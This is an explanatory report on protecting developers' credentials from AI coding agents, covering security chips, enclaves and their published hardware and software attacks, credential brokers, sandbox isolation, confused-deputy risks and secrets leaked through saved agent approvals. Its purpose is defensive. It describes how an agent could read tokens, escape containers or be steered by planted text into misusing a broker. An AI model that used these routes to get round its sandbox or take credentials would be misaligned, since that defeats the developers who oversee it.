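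In November 2026, researchers at Technische Universität Berlin showed that they could reset this count on AMD-based PCs and some Intel ones, which cut the maximum time needed to guess a four-digit PIN to 40 hours and a six-digit one to 20 days. They had to open the case and attach their own circuit board, which someone who stole a laptop could do but an agent can't. AMD confirmed a flaw in its firmware and planned fixes for most of the affected chips by February 2027.

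As with a passphrase, an agent that can record what the developer types doesn't need to guess the PIN.

Many hardware tokens can require a finger on a sensor before each signature, and Apple's Secure Enclave can require a fingerprint. Software on the laptop can't imitate the touch, because the token reads the sensor directly. An approval box on the screen is much weaker, because an agent that controls the desktop may be able to click it.

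A touch shows that a person is present but not that she knows what she is approving. Most tokens have no screen, so when the light blinks, the developer can't see whether the chip is about to sign her own request or one from the agent. She will usually assume it is hers. If the agent submits 40 sets of changes a day, she will soon touch the token without thinking. Some devices, such as those that hold cryptocurrency keys, have a display where the owner can check the details before approving.

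Requiring a touch therefore works best for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a repository or publishing a release, provided these use a different key from everyday work. It also rules out unattended use. To keep the agent from using the key overnight, the developer can unplug the token and take it with her.

### Browser sessions tied to one device

The most widely available use of this idea for login sessions is in Google's Chrome browser. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie a login session to a key on the user's device, so that infostealers gain less from copying cookies. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, describes how it works:

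1. When the user logs in, Chrome creates a key pair and stores the private key in secure hardware, if the device has any.
2. The website issues a cookie that expires soon.
3. When the cookie expires, Chrome proves that it still has the private key, and the website issues another cookie.

Google made DBSC publicly available on Windows in spring 2026. The first version to include it was Chrome 146 according to Ackerman and colleagues, but Chrome 145 according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. Mac support was still to come in April, and *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that it would use the Secure Enclave. On 28 May, Google turned DBSC on by default for users of its Workspace office software on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials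 (DBSC)* (2026).

With Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a thief needs continued access to the device to keep using stolen cookies, which hurts criminals who sell cookies more than an agent that works there all day. If a website's cookies last ten minutes, a thief who copies one to another machine has at most ten minutes to use it. An agent on the developer's machine can copy the next one too, or use her browser while she is logged in. Each website has to add support for DBSC, and it covers browser sessions, not the tokens that scripts use.

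### A program the agent can't look into

A key store signs whatever it receives. It can't distinguish a request to submit changes from a request to delete the repository, particularly if it receives only a hash. A program that the agent can't alter has to check the content of the request, and an enclave is one way to run such a program on the same machine.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. Newer designs, called confidential virtual machines, protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that a confidential virtual machine is meant to stay safe even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. The main versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which run on servers. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE)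 for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that all three major cloud providers offer SEV-SNP and that applications can run inside TDX without changes.

Unlike a key store, an enclave can protect a bearer token. The developer could put the token in a small program inside the enclave that accepts requests from the agent and rejects any that don't submit changes to one repository. The program would encrypt the rest for the service before they leave protected memory, so the agent would see only encrypted traffic. Doing this in software alone would require an ideal obfuscator, whereas an enclave runs the program at close to normal speed.

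Protected memory can hide a secret from the agent only if the agent runs outside it. A developer who puts both the agent and the token in the same confidential virtual machine has protected them from the cloud provider, but has not protected the token from the agent.

### How the token gets in

If the developer stores the token in the program's file, the agent can read it there before the program starts. She has to deliver it afterwards, to a program she can be sure is the right one. Attestation gives her evidence of this. Suppose a server she trusts holds the token:

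1. The developer calculates a hash of the program as it should look when it starts. This is the expected measurement.
2. The security hardware loads the program into protected memory and makes its own measurement.
3. The server sends a fresh random number. The program creates a key pair, and the hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
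4. The server checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the expected one.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the token with the public key and sends it. Only the program in protected memory can decrypt it.

If the agent edits the program so that it prints the token, the measurement changes and the server sends nothing. But the measurement doesn't show whether the program keeps the token secret. If the developer's own version prints the token in an error message, the server will still accept that version, and the agent can read the token in the message.

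The report also doesn't necessarily show which machine the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on systems that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine even though the user had checked a report from a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

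### Attacks that need hands on the machine

In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that defeated these protections by placing a cheap circuit board between a server's processor and its memory.

Battering RAM broke SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The hardware cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, which helped develop the attack. WireTap extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign attestation reports, also on DDR4 servers. The WireTap researchers then developed TEE.fail, which extends their work to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

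Neither company treated these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the latest attack doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no fix. AMD gave the same answer to the researchers from Leuven and Birmingham in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

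A fourth attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used $159 worth of parts to interfere with SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. On TDX, the researchers read a victim's memory and made their own virtual machine pass attestation as someone else's. They had told Intel and AMD in advance.

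De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. That is a strong objection for a customer who distrusts the provider, but it matters less to a developer worried about an agent. The researchers also say DDRop isn't a danger to everyday laptops and phones.

Still, a physical attack on one machine can endanger a secret on another. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say that a stolen attestation key lets anyone "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". An outsider who has hijacked the agent could extract such a key from his own server, run a fake enclave there, and have the agent pass the enclave's report to the developer's server. If that server accepts reports from any genuine chip, it will send him the token. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting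 reports only from the chip in her own machine.

### Attacks by software alone

Software attacks on enclaves are older. In August 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that used a flaw in Intel processors to read secrets from SGX enclaves, including attestation keys. The attacker had to run software on the machine but did not necessarily need control of the operating system. Intel responded by updating the processors' internal code. Foreshadow is the clearest warning for the developer because an agent with an ordinary account might have been able to use it.

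The four attacks on SEV-SNP in the table appeared in 2026. They require much more control.

| Attack | What the attacker could do | Control needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp (January) | Run code inside a confidential virtual machine | The host server, with administrator rights |
| Fabricked (April) | Read and change its memory, forge attestation reports | The host server's software |
| Mior (November) | Read and change its memory, forge attestation reports | The hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card |
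| Skyfall (November) | Read some of its data, including a disk-encryption key | The hypervisor |

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack that affects five generations of AMD processors. Another attack, Fabricked, succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior, from some of the same researchers, worked in all 1,000 attempts. Mior also worked despite an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

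AMD treated these software attacks differently from the physical ones. It had fixed Fabricked before the researchers published Mior, which uses a separate flaw. It listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the firmware only in December for Mior and November for Skyfall. Customers then have to wait for the server maker to pass the update on.

More flaws will probably be found. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only way to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel's TDX software had critical flaws, which were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed at the same time.

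Key stores have had software flaws too. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes one that ordinary applications could trigger, possibly letting them read data stored in the TPM. Two others, disclosed in August 2026, could let an attacker decrypt data meant for the TPM or obtain credentials for false TPM keys. Exploiting them requires privileged access to the TPM, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. AMD had supplied fixes for most of its processors by May, but the fixes protect only machines whose owners have installed them.

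### Which agents a chip constrains

No one has publicly shown a way for an agent with an ordinary account on an up-to-date machine to extract a signing key created inside a security chip. An agent that is better at reading code will defeat obfuscation sooner, but none of the code it can read contains the chip's key. To extract the key, the agent needs a flaw in the chip or its firmware, and a published flaw can usually be patched.

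The developer has to create the key inside the chip. If she creates it in a file and imports it afterwards, the agent may find the original or a backup. A key created inside the chip has no spare copy, so if she loses the laptop, she has to register a new key with the service.

A separate user account would also hide the key from this agent, at no cost. The chip is more useful if the agent has administrator rights, which some developers give their agents so the agents can install software. Such an agent can read every account's files, but it can't read a key out of the TPM unless a flaw in the TPM exposes it. But it can get the TPM to sign for any program on the machine, so only requiring a touch or running a check in protected memory limits what it does with the key.

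An ordinary virtual machine can also keep a token from an agent if the agent runs inside it and the token stays outside. A confidential virtual machine becomes worth using when the agent manages the host, as an agent that maintains a company's servers might. That agent could have the control that StackWarp, Fabricked and Skyfall require. On a server without the fixes, the hardware only makes the token harder to steal, and DDRop, Mior and Skyfall have all published code that would make stealing it easier.

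## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

A security chip signs data for other programs without revealing its key to them. Ordinary software can do the same if the operating system isolates the program that holds the key from the programs that send it requests. Programmers call this privilege separation, and they relied on it long before AI agents.

### The monitor and the child

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied the idea to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers. An OpenSSH server uses a private key to prove its identity, and must process data from any stranger who connects. In older versions, one process with full control of the machine handled both the key and this data, so a bug in the network code could give a stranger control of the machine and access to the key.

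Provos and colleagues split that process into a monitor and a child. The monitor keeps the key and the special privileges. The child handles the network traffic under an account with almost no rights, and has access to an empty folder instead of the machine's files. To get a signature, the child sends the monitor a hash, and the monitor returns the signature; no request returns the key itself.

The monitor also tracks how far each login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, once each. It shuts down if the child makes a request that isn't allowed at that stage.

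After the split, about a third of the code, counting outside libraries, still ran with special privileges. Provos and colleagues list five known bugs that the split would have contained, including one in a compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. The split required changing only about 2 percent of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it did not measurably slow logins. The main remaining weak point is the interface, because an attacker who controls the child can try to trigger a bug there by sending the monitor malformed requests.

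OpenSSH also comes with a key agent, which is not an AI agent. It is a program that holds a user's private keys and signs data with them on request from the user's other programs.

Signing on request wouldn't help with the developer's bearer token, because her service expects the token itself. The separate program that holds the token also has to send the request to the service.

### The developer's token behind a broker

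A credential broker does this. It is usually a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. Suppose the developer runs her agent in a sandbox and the broker outside it:

1. She gives the broker her token and the address of her code-hosting service. Her script, inside the sandbox, gets only a placeholder, such as the words "proxy-managed".
2. The agent runs the script, which prepares a request to submit changes and puts the placeholder where the token would normally go.
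3. The sandbox's only network connection leads to the broker, which receives the request and decrypts it.
4. The broker compares the request's destination with the address she gave. If they differ, it doesn't attach the token.
5. If they match, the broker replaces the placeholder with the token, encrypts the request for the service and sends it.
6. The broker passes the service's reply back into the sandbox.

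The token is now added to the request only outside the agent's trust domain, so running the script no longer reveals it. The service needs no changes because it receives an ordinary bearer-token request.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also describes tools that run outside the sandbox, which let an agent use a credential without a placeholder. The agent asks such a tool to submit its changes, and the tool makes the authenticated request.

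### Other ways to the token

The broker has to be the sandbox's only route to the network. If there is a second route, the agent may be able to use it to fetch a credential from somewhere else. Many cloud machines can reach an internal address that issues credentials for the machine itself, and those credentials might open the store where the broker keeps its secrets. Something outside the sandbox has to block all other traffic, because the agent can change proxy settings inside it.

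The agent also mustn't share the broker's memory or be able to read or change the broker's files. Docker's *Manage credentials*, part of the documentation for its sandbox product, describes a broker that can fetch a credential by running a helper program on the host, the computer outside the sandbox. If the agent could edit the helper, it could run its own code on the host. Docker therefore tells users to keep the helper, and everything it loads, out of any folder the sandbox can write to.

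Binding the token to named destinations prevents a simpler theft, in which an agent addresses a request to an outsider's server and the broker attaches the real token. Anthropic's hosted agent service offers an "unrestricted" setting for credentials, under which the broker attaches the secret to requests for any address the sandbox may contact. If the sandbox may contact the whole internet, the secret can be sent to any server on it.

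For secrets that users define, Docker's broker replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers (the fields that accompany a web request), never in the body. If it also replaced the placeholder in the body, the agent could post the placeholder as a comment on the developer's repository and read the real token in the published comment.

Finally, the service might send the token back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For the same user-defined secrets, Docker's broker searches each reply for the secret, in its original form and in three common encodings, and masks any match. It blocks partial replies, presumably because the search would miss a secret that was cut in half. Docker concedes that this filtering can't guarantee anything, since a service could also split the secret across several fields.

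### Moving credentials out of Claude's container

Anthropic rebuilt Claude Managed Agents, its cloud service for running customers' agents, along these lines. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explained the redesign in April 2026. At first, a single container held the software that calls the model, the code Claude wrote and the credentials. An attacker who planted text for Claude to read only had to "convince Claude to read its own environment". With the tokens found there, the attacker could start new sessions without restrictions and delegate work to them.

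Anthropic moved the software that calls the model out of the container, which now serves only as a place to run code and edit files. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division after their study of leaky skills, with separate memory and network access for the model and for the code it runs. Anthropic then used two patterns to keep tokens away from that code:

- **A token bundled with a resource.** When a sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's token to copy the repository into it, and connects the token to the copy's link with the original. The agent can then fetch and submit changes with the program git without handling the token.
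- **A vault and a proxy.** For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, the tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude's call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and calls the outside service.

With the vault, the sandbox contains no credential for the outside service. The April account is less clear about the repository token. It says that Anthropic wires the token "into the local git remote", which could mean that the token is stored in the local repository's settings, where the agent could read it even though it doesn't need to.

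Later descriptions remove the doubt. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) lists tokens for GitHub repositories among those kept in the vault. *Managed Agents*, apparently Anthropic's own reference text, states that the repository token never enters the container and that a proxy adds it after a request leaves the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, command-line tools now work the same way, with the sandbox holding a placeholder and the service adding the real key only to requests for domains the customer has approved.

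Anthropic considered giving the sandbox narrower tokens instead, but objected that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", while Claude keeps getting more capable. For example, someone who grants read access to a single repository assumes the agent won't find a forgotten password in it that gives access to something else.

That is a good reason to keep even a narrow token out of the sandbox. A broad token is still risky behind the broker, because the agent can make any request that both the token and the broker allow. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* therefore tells customers to give their tokens the minimum permissions.

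In April 2026 an outside firm, Pluto Security, tested part of this design from inside one of the sandboxes and described the results in *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The testers found no vault secrets there, and they couldn't reach the internet when they bypassed the proxy settings. The sandbox did contain a token for the proxy, valid for four hours, which any program inside could read. But the proxy rejected the token when the testers tried it from another container.

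Pluto Security was more critical of the default settings, which let a new agent use all eight built-in tools without asking for approval and connect to any public address. The vault also protects only what customers put in it, so the agent can read a key that a customer pastes into its instructions or leaves in a file.

### Docker's sandbox and its settings

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a version for a developer's own computer. Its sandbox runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), where the agent has administrator rights. The real credentials stay on the host, normally in the operating system's credential store. The broker also runs on the host.

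The weakest point in the developer's setup is her project folder. When she starts the sandbox from that folder in the usual way, the agent can read and write everything in it. If her old token file and script are still there, the agent can decrypt the token as easily as before, despite the broker. Docker also has a mode in which the agent works on a private copy and can't change the original folder, but the agent can still read the original, including files that git ignores. She has to delete the old token file, and she should also cancel the token, because the agent may already have copied it.

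An agent with write access to project files can also cause commands to run outside the sandbox. Some of these files contain commands that run automatically when the developer commits a change or opens the project in her editor. If the agent alters one of them, the commands run on the host under her account. Docker advises her to review such files as she would changes from a stranger.

Other settings also weaken the separation:

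- Docker gives the sandbox access to the developer's SSH key agent by default, although newer add-on packages must request it. Her private keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can ask for signatures.
- An add-on package can turn on a "passthrough" option for OAuth, a common login system, which sends the real token into the sandbox.
- According to Docker, the default list of permitted addresses includes broad patterns, one of which covers many unrelated Google services.
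- MCP tools that the developer installs locally run on the host with its permissions, and the agent can call them.

The placeholder design has spread to other providers. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes it for agents on Google's Gemini service, which keep a dummy GitHub token in the sandbox.

### Sixteen probes

Few people have published tests of whether brokers work. In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested one made by Corvic, the company where they work (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). They ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, each with access to one outside service, and wrote down the expected result of every check in advance.

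All 16 checks gave the expected result. The researchers searched for credentials in the sandbox's environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) and in 12 file locations where they often end up, and found none. They sent requests to three echo services, websites that return whatever they receive, and no token came back. Two unrelated services received no credential either, and the cloud's internal credential addresses didn't respond. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the program that sent it contained no token. That check was needed because a sandbox with no working network connection would have passed most of the others.

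The other connection, to the economic statistics database FRED, failed because FRED requires the key in the web address and Corvic's broker had been set up to send it in a header. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work.

The result shows that the token wasn't left exposed and that the broker didn't send it to any of the unpermitted destinations the researchers tried. It is much weaker evidence that the token is safe from a determined agent, because nobody tried to extract it. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test redirects, in which a permitted service forwards a request to another address, or a permitted service that an attacker controls. They describe the study as a functional check on a small, hand-picked set of cases.

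An audit of real agents shows why people adopt brokers, but not how well brokers resist attack. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the audit, which covered nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent had 12 keys in a settings file that loads whenever a command line opens. Another kept all its credentials in a file that every account on the machine could read. Maiti's design replaces these files with a broker in a separate container beside each agent, so the agent's own container holds no keys.

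### Tokens that expire and do less

Even with a broker, tokens need to be short-lived and narrow in scope. Someone who bypasses the broker can do much less damage with a one-hour token for one repository than with a one-year token for all of them. The service itself enforces these limits, so they still apply after the boundary around the agent has failed.

The broker in turn makes short-lived tokens more useful, because they are renewed outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them. Anthropic's service starts using a new key with the next request, without restarting the agent. Docker's broker can fetch credentials from a password manager. It keeps each one for 55 minutes by default, but it can instead fetch the credential again for every use.

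Even a one-hour token can last longer than a task needs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that cancels permissions as soon as a subtask ends. Suppose the developer's agent spends 20 minutes fixing a bug and then moves on to writing documentation. An ordinary one-hour token would let it keep submitting code for another 40 minutes, while PORTICO would withdraw that permission once the bug fix was done.

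A broker can also enforce rules that the service doesn't offer. Maiti's broker limits the rate and size of the agent's requests. Unlike an obfuscated program, a broker can enforce a daily limit, because it keeps the count where the agent can't change it.

### From separate processes to separate machines

The broker's protection depends on what it shares with the agent. Each boundary in the table leaves the two sharing something that the agent might attack.

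| Boundary | What the agent and broker share | What the agent would have to get past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate processes, same account | Files, and on some systems access to memory | Very little |
| Separate accounts | The kernel | The kernel's access checks |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings |
| Container with a substitute kernel | The host's kernel, mostly out of direct reach | The substitute, then the host's kernel |
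| Virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs virtual machines | That software |
| Separate machine | A network connection | The broker's own interface |

Account separation costs almost nothing, but it fails if the agent has administrator rights on the host.

Containers all use the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest model they tested could escape from every container in which they had planted a known weakness. They cite British government advice to treat virtual-machine isolation as the minimum.

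The substitute kernel in the table is a program such as gVisor, which itself handles most of the requests a container makes to the operating system. Anthropic puts the resulting slowdown at 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files, but close to zero for pure calculation. Maiti measured a smaller effect on agents, with file reads taking 20 to 40 percent longer. New connections took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is negligible when the model needs at least half a second to respond.

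A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that the agent would then have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Amazon uses a program named Firecracker to run its customers' code in virtual machines. According to Anthropic, Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, so a developer could give every task a new one.

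Virtual machines on the same computer still share a processor. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Weissman and colleagues in which one form of processor attack leaked data between Firecracker virtual machines, although it didn't work on the same hardware without virtual machines. Putting the broker on another computer removes that risk. The agent can then attack the broker only through the requests it sends, the weakness Provos and colleagues identified in OpenSSH's monitor.

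The table's order comes mostly from reasoning about design. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems on a shared test, and Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. How the developer configures the system probably matters more than which of the two she chooses. For example, a virtual machine with her token file in a shared folder protects the token less than a plain container that has no access to the file.

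### What a broker costs

Most of the setup work comes from encryption. A program normally encrypts its request so that only the service can read it, and a broker can't add a token to a request it can't read. The developer therefore has to make the sandbox trust the broker's certificate, so that programs encrypt their requests for the broker instead. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly, which fails in a properly closed sandbox until the developer redirects their traffic. Tools that run outside the sandbox avoid both problems, but somebody has to write one for each service.

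Swapping a placeholder for a token works only if the program sends its secret unchanged. A program that signs with a secret key would produce a useless signature from a placeholder, so the broker would have to do the signing. Some programs check a credential's format at startup, and Docker lets users choose a placeholder that matches. Masking a secret in a reply can also make the reply unreadable to the program that requested it.

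Delays depend on how much moves out of the sandbox. Listen Labs, as described in *We lied to our Claude Code agent*, decided against running the agent's control software outside because every file read and command would become a network request of about 100 milliseconds. A task with 300 such steps would take 30 seconds longer. A broker alone delays only the requests that pass through it. Anthropic did move the control software out, and the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60 percent because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start.

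The most serious drawback is that the broker becomes a target. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets it stored for its users' applications, and advised affected users to replace their secrets. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took every secret, but the users had to treat all of them as stolen.

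A broker is also harder to check for bugs than OpenSSH's monitor, the program that inspired it. The monitor had about 900 lines of code and answered a short list of requests. A broker that decrypts web traffic, edits it and searches the replies needs far more code, and the agent chooses much of the data the broker processes. Running a separate broker for each agent, as Maiti does, limits the loss from a break-in, as long as each broker holds only the credentials its own agent needs.

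## What can still go wrong when the agent holds no credential?

A credential broker keeps the developer's token out of her agent's sandbox, but it adds the token to the requests the agent sends to her code-hosting service, so those requests carry her authority. If the token permits deleting repositories as well as submitting changes to them, a broker that checks only the destination will attach the token to both kinds of request, since both go to the same service. The agent can then delete a repository even though it can't read the token.

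### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority led it to. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the folder where it stored them. That folder also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

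The compiler had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which to use for a given file. Hardy finds problems with the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, customers could still overwrite other sensitive files in the folder. If it refused to write to the folder at all, it would block people with a good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

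Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it just by typing its name.

The developer's broker could work similarly. For each task, she could give the agent a handle that only lets it submit changes to one repository, instead of letting it send any request to the service. The agent would have no way to request a deletion or name another repository.

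However, the agent is also a deputy. It reads the developer's instructions and strangers' bug reports as one stream of text, and it may act on either with the developer's authority. Hardy's design would have required the customer to supply his own capability, but a stranger who plants text in a bug report doesn't need one because the agent already has the handle. If that text leads the agent to submit a harmful change, the broker receives the kind of request the developer allowed.

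### Corvic's ratings of its own broker

Kenney and colleagues, who tested Corvic's broker with 16 checks, also rated eight threats with and without the broker. Each score is the threat's likelihood times its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Planted text misleads the agent | 25 | 12 |
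| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| The credential has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A credential leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures a connection wrongly | 9 | 6 |

Corvic's staff made these judgements about their own product, and Kenney and colleagues say the judgements are only meant for setting priorities. The drop from 20 to 15 doesn't mean that the risk fell by a quarter. On these scales, 20 has to be 4 times 5 and 15 has to be 3 times 5, so the difference is probably one point on one scale.

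The pattern is still plausible, because it follows from what a broker does. The largest drops are for threats in which the agent or an outsider gets a copy of the secret. The threat from excessive permissions barely drops, since a token that can delete repositories can still delete them when a broker holds it. Planted text remains a serious threat because it works by changing what the agent chooses to do. Kenney and colleagues cite a test in which none of ten defences against such text proved robust. They suggest running a standard set of these attacks against an agent with a broker, which would replace their estimate with a measurement.

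### A vault shared by the whole workspace

A broker can also act for the wrong person without any planted text. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 post by the blogger hi120ki, reviewed Anthropic's hosted agent service, which keeps customers' credentials in vaults outside the sandbox. A customer's whole workspace shares these vaults. Anthropic warned in its console that "anyone with API key access can use this credential in an agent session".

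Suppose an engineer and a personnel manager at the same company each have a vault holding their token for Notion, an online service for documents. The engineer starts an agent session but selects the manager's vault. His agent can now read personnel files that he couldn't open with his own Notion account. The proxy used the token from the selected vault, but nothing checked whether the person who started the session owned that vault.

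hi120ki recommends that only administrators use the console. Everyone else would register their credentials through a separate page, which confirms who they are and starts sessions with their own vault. hi120ki has published software for this. It works only if ordinary users don't have API keys for the workspace, because anyone with such a key can still select any vault.

The vault also couldn't narrow a token's permissions, so the customer had to restrict them when creating the token. If a Slack token allowed both reading and posting messages, every session that used it could do both.

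### Permissions, checks and approvals

The simplest remedy for misuse is a narrow token, whose limits the service enforces even if the broker doesn't. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that an agent with a read-only task never has write access. But the agent needs some authority to be useful, and a service may not offer permissions as narrow as the task.

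A broker can add its own checks. Kenney and colleagues propose checking each request's destination, type, format and volume, and whether the user is entitled to make it. Ordinary code should enforce these rules, because planted text can't override them there.

Such rules don't check whether the code in a permitted change is any good. They can also miss harm from a combination of permitted requests. Suppose the agent may read a private repository and post comments on a public one. Planted text could lead it to copy private code into a public comment, much as in the 2025 incident that Ganesan described. To catch this, the broker would have to track what the agent had read. It's easier to give the two tasks to separate agents with separate permissions.

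A person can approve or reject each of the most serious actions. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for actions such as deletions, publication, bulk exports and permission changes. According to hi120ki, Anthropic's service lets customers sort the tools on a connected server into those the agent may use freely, those that need approval every time, and those it may never use. A customer could let the agent read Notion pages freely, require approval to create them, and forbid deleting them.

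Requiring approval has the same weakness as requiring a touch on a security token, because people who have to approve dozens of routine requests stop reading them. Agent software therefore often offers to remember an answer, and in one widely used agent that feature turned out to leak passwords.

### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves the exact command in a settings file in the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a test database with a command containing the database's password. If the user permanently approves that command, the password is saved in plain text, and anyone can read it if the user later publishes the folder.

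Apiiro, a security company, measured how often this happens and found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the settings file and found 1,379 of the secrets in 1,122 copies, about 1.1 percent of those examined. The other 1,160 secrets came from older versions of files, shared settings and saved chats with agents. Apiiro didn't try to log in with any of them, so nobody knows how many still worked.

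The risk grows as approvals accumulate. According to Cornelißen, Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Apiiro also reproduced the problem with recent models, which suggests that the cause is how Claude Code saves approvals and that a better model wouldn't fix it. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command this way by default. By 8 November, the head of Claude Code had said Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals, according to IT Post.

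Lakera, another security company, had found the same file on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software that developers publish for others to install. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of these copies, 33, or about one in 13, contained working credentials. That share is much higher than Apiiro's, but it rests on only 33 files, and people who publish packages may use more credentials than the average GitHub user.

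### How many secrets leak?

The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025. The count covers human programmers as well as agents. GitGuardian's software looks for keys in the known formats of particular services, and uses machine learning to recognize passwords and other secrets with no fixed format. It then removes probable false alarms, but a match doesn't prove that a secret still works.

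GitGuardian reports that the number of secrets leaked in public commits rose 34 percent from 2024. It reprocessed its older data with an improved filter so that both years were counted the same way, which makes this a fairer comparison than the 21 percent rise over the 23.8 million secrets it originally reported for 2024. But the number of public commits grew by 43 percent, so a typical commit was slightly less likely to leak a secret than a year earlier.

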